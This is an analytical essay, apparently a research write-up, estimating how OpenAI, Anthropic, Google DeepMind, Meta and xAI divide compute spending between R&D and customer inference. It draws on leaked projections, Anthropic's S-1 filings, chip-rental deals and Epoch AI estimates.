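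OpenAI seems to have planned an uneven split. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* cited a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute that year. Epoch AI had also noted reports that the whole cloud bill would exceed $15 billion. R&D compute came in below its projection. Meanwhile, the cost of inference quadrupled, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, based on The Information's reporting. Demand for ChatGPT and for direct access to the models exceeded OpenAI's expectations, and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. Its gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, below its target of 46%.

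R&D still gained many chips even though its share of spending fell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later. Applying each year's spending split to its year-end fleet gives R&D about 285,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025, roughly three times as many. The conversion is rough because the split could have changed during the year.

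The change also makes diverting compute from customers to R&D more important. Moving every customer-serving chip to R&D would have increased R&D compute by 36% in 2024 and nearly doubled it in 2025. Moving only the compute that served free users would have added about 48% in 2025, with no immediate loss of subscription revenue. But some free users later become subscribers, and OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 2026.

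The leaked accounts for 2025 show higher R&D spending than Sevilla and colleagues had estimated. TechSpot gives total R&D expenses of $19.18 billion, including staff and other costs, compared with their estimate of about $15 billion. TechSpot also reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending went to Microsoft, which is more than they had estimated for all R&D compute. If all of that money paid for compute, R&D's share in 2025 was at least 55% and the total compute bill was higher than $16.3 billion, but some of it may have paid for other things.

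Cost of revenue in the same accounts was $7.5 billion, compared with the $4.5 billion reported for serving paying users. Part of the gap may be OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, which would have come to $2.6 billion at the reported rate of about 20% of revenue. Companies normally count such payments as cost of revenue, but they are not a cost of running chips. Treating the whole $7.5 billion as compute for paying customers would then overstate spending on that compute by more than half.

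Final training runs probably took an even smaller part of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because new methods of training models to reason had made post-training much more effective. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. But the new methods required many experiments, especially on larger models, and OpenAI had little time because its competitors were moving quickly. The final model was therefore cheaper to train, though not necessarily cheaper to develop. The estimate of a smaller share for final runs is an inference from GPT-5, OpenAI's best-known release of 2025, and OpenAI trained other models that year.

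### The $50 billion budget for 2026

While testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk in May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power that year, according to Anews' *OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026* (2026). That is about three times the 2025 figure. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, so the final total may be higher.

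Brockman's figure covers all uses. The best clue to the split is an internal projection from February 2026, which The Decoder also describes. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Subtracting the $32 billion from Brockman's total leaves $18 billion for everything else, which puts R&D at about 64% of the total.

| Period | R&D compute | Customer inference | R&D share | Basis |
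|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Leaked figures, last quarter projected |
| 2025 | $8.3 billion | over $8 billion | about 50% | Estimates from press reports |
| 2026 | $32 billion | up to $18 billion | about 64% | Projection and budget; no public record of the actual split |
| 2027 | about $65 billion | no public figure | unknown | Projection |
| Through 2030 | nearly $440 billion | up to $225 billion | about 66% | Projection |

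The projected margins allow a rough check. OpenAI forecast revenue of $30 billion for 2026 and gross margins of 52% to 67% in the coming years. If the 2026 margin was 52%, serving customers would cost about $14 billion. Adding $32 billion for training gives $46 billion, fairly close to Brockman's total, and R&D's share would be 69%. On either calculation, OpenAI planned to shift its compute spending back toward R&D after the even split of 2025.

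OpenAI may not have kept to its plan for 2026. Customer demand made the forecast for 2025 wrong, and revenue has also grown quickly in 2026. PYMNTS reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, about 50% more than in the second quarter. Those two quarters together brought in nearly $17 billion, more than half of the $30 billion that OpenAI had forecast for the whole year. Serving that demand may have taken more compute than OpenAI expected in February, although more efficient inference could have offset some of the increase.

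The "training" figure in the February projection may also exclude some experiments and internal AI labor. In 2024, OpenAI listed some research compute separately. If it did so again, the $32 billion understates R&D, which would also include part of the remaining $18 billion.

The longer-term figures are even less certain. *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that a source told Reuters in February that OpenAI was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. The projection described by The Decoder put the cost of training and running models at $665 billion over the same period, with about two-thirds for training. By July, the compute total had risen to $856 billion in an investor presentation, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The two-thirds share for training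 predates that increase and may not apply to the additional compute.

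## What Anthropic's stock-market filings show

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than the leaked OpenAI projections because it covers money the company has already spent, and securities law makes the company liable for false statements in it. Anthropic published the S-1 on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2. Another amendment on November 10 set the price range for the shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The 2026 accounts are unaudited, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic warns on the cover of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

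In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to R&D and internal use, up from at least 51% a year earlier. The share spent on serving customers fell even though revenue rose fourteenfold.

### The first halves of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic reports its revenue, total compute spending and cost of revenue in the S-1. Tom's Hardware used these and other figures to estimate how much of the compute went to free users and how much was left for R&D.

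| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | S-1 |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | S-1 |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | S-1 |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |
| R&D and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |
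| Paying customers' share of compute | at most 44% | at most 27% | Tom's Hardware calculation |
| Paying and free customers' share | at most 49% | at most 34% | Calculated from the rows above |

Cost of revenue is an upper limit on the cost of compute used by paying customers, because companies usually include other costs in it, such as payment fees and support staff. If those other costs made up a tenth of the $2.38 billion, paying customers used $2.14 billion of compute, or 24% of the total.

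If Anthropic books the cost of free access under sales and marketing, that line sets a ceiling on it. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts the line at $120 million for the first half of 2025, and free access must have cost less than that because the line also covers advertising and partner fees. A year later, the line had grown to $3.2 billion, but $2.7 billion of the increase was in fees to partners, including the cloud companies that resell Claude. That leaves about $0.5 billion for free access, advertising and everything else, so even Tom's Hardware's $640 million looks too high.

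The R&D figure is total compute minus cost of revenue and the ceiling on free access. Both subtracted amounts are upper limits, so the result is a lower limit. If free access had cost nothing, R&D and internal use would have received $6.57 billion in the first half of 2026, or 73% of the total. The share was between 66% and 73%, or somewhat higher if cost of revenue includes much besides compute. The same calculation gives 51–56% for the first half of 2025. Both ranges include any use of Claude by Anthropic's staff, some of which is not research.

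Customer inference, including free users, took at most 34% of Anthropic's compute. Many accounts of the filing give 27%, which leaves out free users. Moving all customer inference compute to R&D would have increased R&D compute by about 50% in the first half of 2026 and nearly doubled it a year earlier. Moving only the compute used by free users would have added at most 11%. At OpenAI, the same step would have added about 48% in 2025, because ChatGPT's free users consume far more compute.

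Anthropic also put most of its additional compute spending into R&D and internal use. That spending rose by $6.6 billion between the two half-years. Roughly 70% of the increase went to those two uses, and about a fifth went to serving paying customers.

### Why customers took a smaller share

Revenue rose fourteenfold while cost of revenue rose only 2.3-fold. Each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving paying customers brought in $6.84 in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.14 a year earlier. This sixfold rise combines two factors:

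revenue per serving dollar = average price per token × tokens served per dollar

The second factor rises when models need less computation, when chips cost less per unit of computation, or when chips spend less time idle.

Efficiency has improved. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes compute costs falling across the industry as chips and software get better, although usage is growing faster. In September 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying it made this cut "while preserving our margins". If the percentage margin stayed the same, Anthropic's own cost per task also fell by about 40%. A sixfold gain would require three or four successive improvements of that size. However, these claims are Anthropic's own, and Opus 5.5 was released after the first half of the year.

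Prices are harder to assess because Anthropic sells models at very different rates. The research firm Sacra, in its company profile *Anthropic*, lists prices per million output tokens of $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. A customer who moves from Sonnet to Fable therefore pays five times as much per output token, but Anthropic may not earn five times as much per chip because stronger models usually need more compute per token. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Higher prices for the same work are therefore an unlikely explanation, although customers may have shifted toward models with better margins.

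Part of the increase comes from accounting. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's revenue includes the cut that cloud marketplaces keep. These marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Their fees don't reduce the gross margin. Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after subtracting only serving costs, and 66% after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The second figure was 2% a year earlier, so accounting explains only a small part of the improvement.

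A shortage of chips also held down the serving share. Anthropic states that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Tom's Hardware infers from this that limited supply, and not only efficiency, kept serving costs low. With more chips, Anthropic would have served more customers and spent more on serving them. But a shortage alone cannot explain why each dollar spent on serving earned six times as much, because turning customers away reduces both revenue and serving costs. A shortage can raise revenue per serving dollar indirectly, since a lab with more demand than it can meet has little need to offer discounts and can keep its serving chips busy for more of the day.

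The 27% share reflects Anthropic's priorities as well as its supply of chips. The company runs its chips as one shared pool, so it could have given customers some of the compute that went to R&D. Instead, it used about two-thirds of the total for R&D and internal use while customers wanted more.

Efficiency and fuller use of chips probably explain most of the increase in revenue per serving dollar, while the shortage helps explain why serving costs did not grow faster. The half-year accounts can't separate these effects precisely. The quarterly figures add evidence by showing when revenue outpaced compute spending.

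### Revenue per compute dollar

Anthropic's revenue divided by its total spending on compute and infrastructure gives its revenue per compute dollar. Tom's Hardware reports that this rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio depends on how much of the compute serves paying customers and how much that part earns:

revenue / total compute = (cost of revenue / total compute) × (revenue / cost of revenue)

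- First half of 2025: 43.8% × $1.14 = $0.50
- First half of 2026: 26.6% × $6.84 = $1.82

Revenue per compute dollar more than tripled although a smaller share of the compute was earning revenue.

The figures for the quarters in between follow from published totals and growth rates. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is less certain than the others because it relies on a full-year compute total of $7.3 billion. That total comes from a leaked draft of the S-1, as described in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), a critical commentary on the company's finances.

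| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
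| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

The ratio barely changed in late 2025 and then tripled in two quarters. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, revenue grew by 144% and compute spending by 64%. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12–18 months ahead and records the expense when the capacity becomes available. Its compute therefore "did not fluctuate with in-period demand" in the short run, so a surge in sales raised the ratio.

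This timing makes it unlikely that steady gains in efficiency are the whole explanation. Anthropic must have served the surge in demand by using its chips more fully, moving some of them from other uses, or running models that earned more per chip. The quarterly totals are compatible with any of these.

Sacra warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin because it includes spending beyond serving customers. In the second quarter of 2026, most of the compute behind the $2.08 probably went to research that might earn money only later, or never. Subtracting about $2.7 billion in partner fees from revenue would reduce the figure for the first half of 2026 from $1.82 to about $1.52.

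The ratio also doesn't measure how much revenue Anthropic would immediately lose by moving compute from paying customers to research. Total compute would stay the same, but each dollar of compute moved would give up an average of $6.84 in revenue, based on the first half of 2026 and before partner fees. The loss would probably be smaller for the first chips moved, since they were probably earning less than average.

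### The third quarter and short-term compute

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% from the previous quarter and its compute spending by 78%. More than half of its compute spending in the first nine months of the year came in that quarter. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Rijo, the two main causes were $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

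Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so expensive compute would not have caused a loss on its own. Nolan reports that the adjusted operating margin, which excludes such charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term compute.

Short-term commitments accounted for $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's compute spending. Total compute spending had risen by $4.3 billion since the second quarter, so Anthropic must have already spent at least $0.7 billion on short-term compute in that quarter, unless spending under its longer contracts fell.

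Anthropic says that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, but the size of the premium is not public. The decline in revenue per compute dollar gives a rough idea of how large it would have to be. At the second quarter's ratio of $2.08, revenue of $16.96 billion would have required

$16.96 billion / 2.08 ≈ $8.15 billion

of compute. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion, or $1.71 billion more. If the short-term premium caused all of that difference, the $5.0 billion bought capacity that would have cost $3.29 billion under long-term contracts, which implies a premium of about 52%. Adding back the $600 million that Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts reduces the premium to about 40%.

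These percentages are only illustrations. The second quarter's compute also included some short-term capacity, which would raise the required premium. If Anthropic bought some of the new chips for research, the ratio would have fallen even without a premium.

Tom's Hardware's split ends in June, but the split for the third quarter follows from any assumed gross margin:

paying customers' share of compute = (1 − gross margin) × revenue / total compute

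With revenue at 1.72 times compute, the possible results vary widely:

| Assumed gross margin | Cost of revenue | Paying customers' share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $2.5 billion | 26% |
| 75% | $4.2 billion | 43% |
| 65% | $5.9 billion | 60% |

If Anthropic kept the first half's gross margin, paying customers' share of compute hardly changed. Every ten-point fall in the margin adds about 17 points to that share. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds the capacity it has ordered, so some of the new chips probably served customers. That would have lowered the margin and pushed paying customers' share above 26%.

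A higher share of spending would not necessarily mean a higher share of chips. If the chips serving customers cost 50% more per hour than research chips, a customer share of 34% in dollars would be about 26% in chip-hours. Anthropic may instead assign every use the same average cost per chip-hour, which would make the two shares equal.

In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) considers why revenue growth slowed to be the biggest open question about the company's finances. If a shortage of chips limited sales, more capacity should bring growth back, and customers may take a larger share of the compute. If demand was weakening, Anthropic could move chips to research while giving up less revenue. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic still says it is short of compute, but Nolan sees the price cuts as a hint of pressure from cheaper competitors.

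Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Over time, the company plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term supply, which accounts for most of its $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60% to 40%. The R&D figure came from a December 2025 report by The Information on Anthropic's "optimistic" projections, which put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion. Epoch AI assumed that this included all R&D compute, and based the inference figure on the reported gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI calls the estimates "somewhat speculative" because second-hand reports of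 accounts leave the exact definitions unclear.

The two amounts total $6.8 billion, $0.5 billion less than the $7.3 billion in the leaked draft. Revenue was $4.585 billion, slightly above the projected $4.5 billion. At the same gross margin, the extra revenue would add only about $0.05 billion to inference costs.

The rest of the gap could come from costs outside the two categories. Compute used by free customers belongs in neither training nor cost of revenue. Anthropic may also have counted some experiments and internal use separately from training, and its "compute and infrastructure" total may include items such as storage and networking. Some of the gap may be spending that exceeded the December projection. R&D's share for the year was between 56%, if none of the missing $0.5 billion was R&D compute, and 63%, if all of it was.

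Epoch AI's estimate also fits the half-year figures in the S-1. Subtracting first-half inference spending from Epoch's full-year estimate leaves $1.68 billion for the second half, when revenue was $3.42 billion. That implies a gross margin of 51%, between the 12% of early 2025 and the 85% of early 2026. The estimate also leaves $2.9 billion for R&D compute in the second half, about two and a half times the first-half minimum. A large increase is plausible because total compute spending roughly doubled.

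R&D's share was therefore 51–56% in early 2025, 56–63% in 2025 as a whole, and 66–73% in early 2026. OpenAI had a roughly even split in 2025 and planned to give R&D about 64% in 2026, so the two companies may have ended up with similar splits.

### What the filing leaves out

Anthropic does not report how it divides its R&D compute among final training runs, experiments and internal AI labor. Its R&D expense for the first half of 2026 was $9.74 billion, according to R&D World. If all internal compute use counts as R&D, compute made up at least $5.93 billion of that expense, and most of the rest was presumably pay.

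Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took roughly 10–23% of R&D compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If Anthropic's share were in the same range, final runs would account for $0.6–1.4 billion of its R&D compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving $4.6–5.3 billion for experiments and internal AI labor. Anthropic could differ from all three companies, especially if its own models do more of its research.

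The company also doesn't explain which use caused its compute spending to grow. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that this spending was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Anthropic says expenses rose as its capacity grew, which would be true however it divided the chips.

The November 2 amendment to Anthropic's S-1 filled most of the blanks that drew attention in the first version, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1: Most of the Blanks are Filled* (2026). Those blanks concerned matters such as third-quarter results and contractual obligations, not how Anthropic uses its R&D compute.

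Anthropic also names the chips it uses, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, without giving each type's share or the power capacity of its data centers. Outsiders therefore can't reliably estimate its number of chips from its spending, or tell exactly how fast the fleet is growing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023, growing about fourfold a year. If the fleet grew as fast and the split between R&D and customers stayed the same, about three and a half months of new deliveries would add as much to R&D as giving it every chip that now serves customers.

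## Google, Meta and xAI: labs inside larger companies

OpenAI and Anthropic decide how to use nearly all the compute they pay for. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, gets its chips from Google. Google also uses its chips for search, advertising and YouTube, and rents them to cloud customers. Meta has to split its chips between Meta Superintelligence Labs and the systems that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX rents much of its computing capacity to other AI companies.

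At labs inside larger companies, the parent first decides how much compute goes to the lab and its models. That compute is then divided between R&D and customer inference. Outsiders have fragments of evidence about the parent's decision and almost none about the later split.

### What the labs get

Epoch AI estimated each lab's compute at the end of 2025, including the compute that serves its models to users. The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

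| Lab | Parent's working chips | Lab's share | Lab's compute | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.42 | 46% (32–67%) | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.72 | 52% (33–81%) | 1.00, including 0.09 rented | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 100% (assumed) | 0.64, including 0.06 from other sites and rentals | 0.59–0.79 |

The estimate for Google starts with the chips it owns: 3.73 million H100-equivalents of its own tensor processing units (TPUs) and 1.23 million of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 69% of them were running at the end of the year, because new chips take months to install. It assigns half of the working chips to Google Cloud and half to the rest of the company, then estimates DeepMind's part of each half:

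(50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

DeepMind gets part of the Cloud half because businesses mostly pay for Gemini through Google Cloud. DeepMind uses its share of the other half for research, the Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google's search results.

The 35% and 57% figures are mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) assumed that DeepMind and Meta's lab each used "roughly half" of their parent company's compute "as a first-pass guess". The September model gives ranges instead, but their central values are still close to half.

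One piece of evidence for DeepMind's share is the spending that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports as "Alphabet-level activities". This was $16.8 billion in 2025, mostly for AI research. OpenAI's total R&D expense that year was about $19 billion, but Google probably gets more compute per dollar because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI concludes that Alphabet's spending "weakly suggests" about 1 million H100-equivalents for DeepMind's R&D.

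The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half goes to Cloud, because the two figures together would leave only about 10% for consumer use of Gemini, search, advertising and everything else outside Cloud.

If DeepMind did have 1 million H100-equivalents for R&D, Epoch AI's central estimate of the lab's total compute would leave 0.58 million, or 37%, for serving users. The low end of Epoch's range would leave almost nothing for users, and the high end would leave about 60%. It is unclear from this evidence whether DeepMind divides its compute much as Anthropic does or gives users a much larger share.

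The assumption for Meta is no firmer. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommender systems, which rank content and ads, used 50–60% of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis attributed to the lab about half of the compute Meta added that year. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) would support its core business, but that statement doesn't give the lab's share of AI chips. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of capital expenditure went to AI and the core business took just over half of the total, recommenders would account for about 30% of the AI spending.

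Meta hired many prominent researchers later in 2025, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". The lab's share of Meta's compute may have risen after the podcast estimates, so one-half could have been too low by December. Epoch AI calls its own range for Meta "vibe-sy".

These ranges are wide enough to change the ranking of the labs. At the end of 2025, DeepMind could have had far more compute than OpenAI or only a little over half as much. Epoch AI is more confident about xAI because SpaceX has disclosed the number of chips in its main data centers.

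### How Alphabet divides its chips

Alphabet's executives have described the first stage of the split more openly than Meta's. Epoch AI cites a press report that Google expected to give Cloud around half of its computing capacity in 2025. On the February 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said "just over half" of machine-learning compute would go to Cloud that year, as MarketBeat reported. Both figures are plans, and Alphabet hasn't specified whether it measures the share in dollars, electrical power or computing speed. With a mix of old and new chips, the share would be different for each measure.

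Ashkenazi said at a conference that Google had ended "multiple quarters in a row" with more demand for Cloud services than it could supply (Alphabet, 2026). She said that managers allocate compute by adding up demand from inside and outside the company and estimating the return on each use, and that they reallocate if demand changes. Some returns are near and fairly certain, while others depend on experiments that may take years to produce them. The Gemini models are a special case because they support every other business.

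A process like this should favor Cloud when its customers have signed contracts and are waiting. Cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Alphabet also needs the money, because it spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure that quarter and its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash.

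Some of Google's researchers think they are losing the competition for its chips. Researchers, search and Cloud all want the same ones, according to *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher, said in the report that "every TPU has three suitors" and that a speculative project is in a tough position against a paying customer. Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a later CNBC report that many researchers were frustrated by limited access to TPUs while Google Cloud sold the chips to rivals such as Anthropic.

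SemiAnalysis went further in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* (August 2026), arguing that Google Cloud had won the fight for compute and that DeepMind had no chance of returning to the frontier. This is an opinionated reading of staff departures, and Google has since launched a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepMind's compute grew from about 420,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.58 million a year later, although the 2024 figure is especially uncertain. Researchers can still be short of chips during such fast growth, because their plans grow too.

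More efficient serving could ease the competition for compute. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Gemini's serving cost per unit fell 78% over 2025, enough for the same spending to serve about four and a half times as much use. But the number of tokens Google's models process for outside software more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so growth in use could absorb nearly all of a saving that large.

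### xAI as the opposite case

Google's researchers complain that outsiders get chips the researchers could use. SpaceX also offers outsiders chips, which were originally meant for xAI to train Grok. In May 2026, xAI's competitor Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic used the capacity to raise usage limits for Claude subscribers, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026).

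Further agreements followed. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic's payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the contracted capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The payments could total at most $120.5 billion through 2029, and either company can cancel after the first months.

Google signed a similar contract for about 110,000 Nvidia chips at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. According to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*, Google wanted "bridge capacity" because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, was higher than expected. Epoch AI estimates that these chips equal about 280,000 H100s, which gives a price of

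$920 million / (280,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour

For comparison, Epoch AI cites prices of $1.30 to $1.60 for large cloud contracts in August 2025. Market prices had risen about 30% by May 2026, so Google is paying at least twice the usual rate. Some of the extra money may be for the other equipment in the contract and the right to leave early.

If Anthropic pays the same rate as Google, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100-equivalents. Google and a smaller tenant, the AI startup Reflection, would bring the tenants' total to nearly 1.3 million. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million by early 2027, and Colossus 1 adds nearly 0.3 million. Tenants would use about 60% of the two sites' compute, leaving xAI around 0.8 million. That is more than xAI had at the end of 2025 but less than the 1.1 million Epoch AI estimates for mid-2026. These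 figures are rough because Anthropic's price per chip isn't public.

SpaceX's decision suggests that Musk expected an extra H100-equivalent hour of xAI research to be worth less than about $4.50. He may still have valued research compute highly, because the rent was at least twice the market rate, so each hour rented out could pay for two hours of computing elsewhere or help build the next data center. SpaceX was also preparing to go public, and its AI business lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $818 million. Three months of Anthropic's original payments would more than cover that loss.

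xAI may also have had trouble using the chips well. Several of its co-founders had left, and Musk said in March that Grok needed to be rebuilt. A lab without enough good researchers or a sound codebase would gain less from additional chips than a stronger lab would. xAI's rentals are therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic would value research compute, especially in a takeoff.

Musk said that SpaceX itself had asked for a short initial lease term so it could reclaim the chips if its own needs rose sharply, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026).

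Under the deal, Google agreed to pay about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour to serve more business customers, even though Epoch AI thinks Google's own TPUs cost it under $1. Google preferred this to turning those customers away or taking enough chips from research, search or other Cloud customers. Some of those chips may have been under contract, so the price doesn't directly measure what they were worth in research.

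### What a parent could redirect

A standalone lab can increase its R&D compute quickly only by renting more chips or taking them from its own customers. A parent company can also take chips from businesses unrelated to the lab's models. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that at the end of 2025, about 1.1 million of Google's H100-equivalents were serving Cloud customers' non-Gemini workloads, and about 0.7 million more were running Google's other products. If DeepMind had 1 million for R&D, the chips from Google's own products would increase its R&D compute by about 70% and the Cloud chips would add another 110%, without taking any compute from Gemini's users.

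Google's contracts with Cloud customers make it hard for DeepMind to take over Cloud's chips. Cloud had a $240 billion backlog of signed business at the end of 2025. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that Anthropic alone arranged for up to 1 million TPUs and well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. A gigawatt is about 1 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for Google's TPUs, or nearly two-thirds of DeepMind's estimated total at the end of 2025. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so cutting off Anthropic's supply would damage that investment. Alphabet now sells some TPUs to customers as well, which makes those chips permanently unavailable to DeepMind.

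No outside customer is waiting for the chips that run Google's own products, but those chips support a business that Google would be reluctant to weaken. Advertising brought in $82 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost two-thirds of Alphabet's revenue. Google could probably take some chips from experimental features with little effect on sales, but far fewer from the systems that match ads to searches.

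Meta faces a simpler version of the same problem because it had no large cloud business at the end of 2025, so it could have moved chips without breaking contracts with outside customers. Its recommenders and other core systems used about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, and giving all of those chips to the lab would have raised the lab's compute by about 80%. But those systems support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year. Meta credits better recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram video. Meta may also start renting out chips, which would create contracts with outside customers.

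SpaceX could take back nearly all the chips it rents out by about the end of June 2027. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with 90 days' notice once the periods that bar cancellation expire in January and March 2027. News Ghana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million* reports the same notice period for Google's contract after December 31, 2026. But SpaceX would lose a large share of its revenue. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of it in the third quarter of 2026.

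Anthropic would lose any capacity that SpaceX reclaimed, so a parent company that moved chips to its own lab could also slow a rival. In its S-1, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic is arranging to lease chips directly and have partners run them in dedicated data centers, partly to depend less on these companies.

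## How much compute the labs' own AI workers use

Internal AI labor is the least documented of the four uses of compute. No lab publishes how much compute its own AI workers use, but in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI gave figures for how heavily their researchers use agents. A rough calculation from those figures suggests that agents used perhaps 2–6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in August 2026. The inputs are so uncertain that the true share could be a fraction of 1% or as much as 30%.

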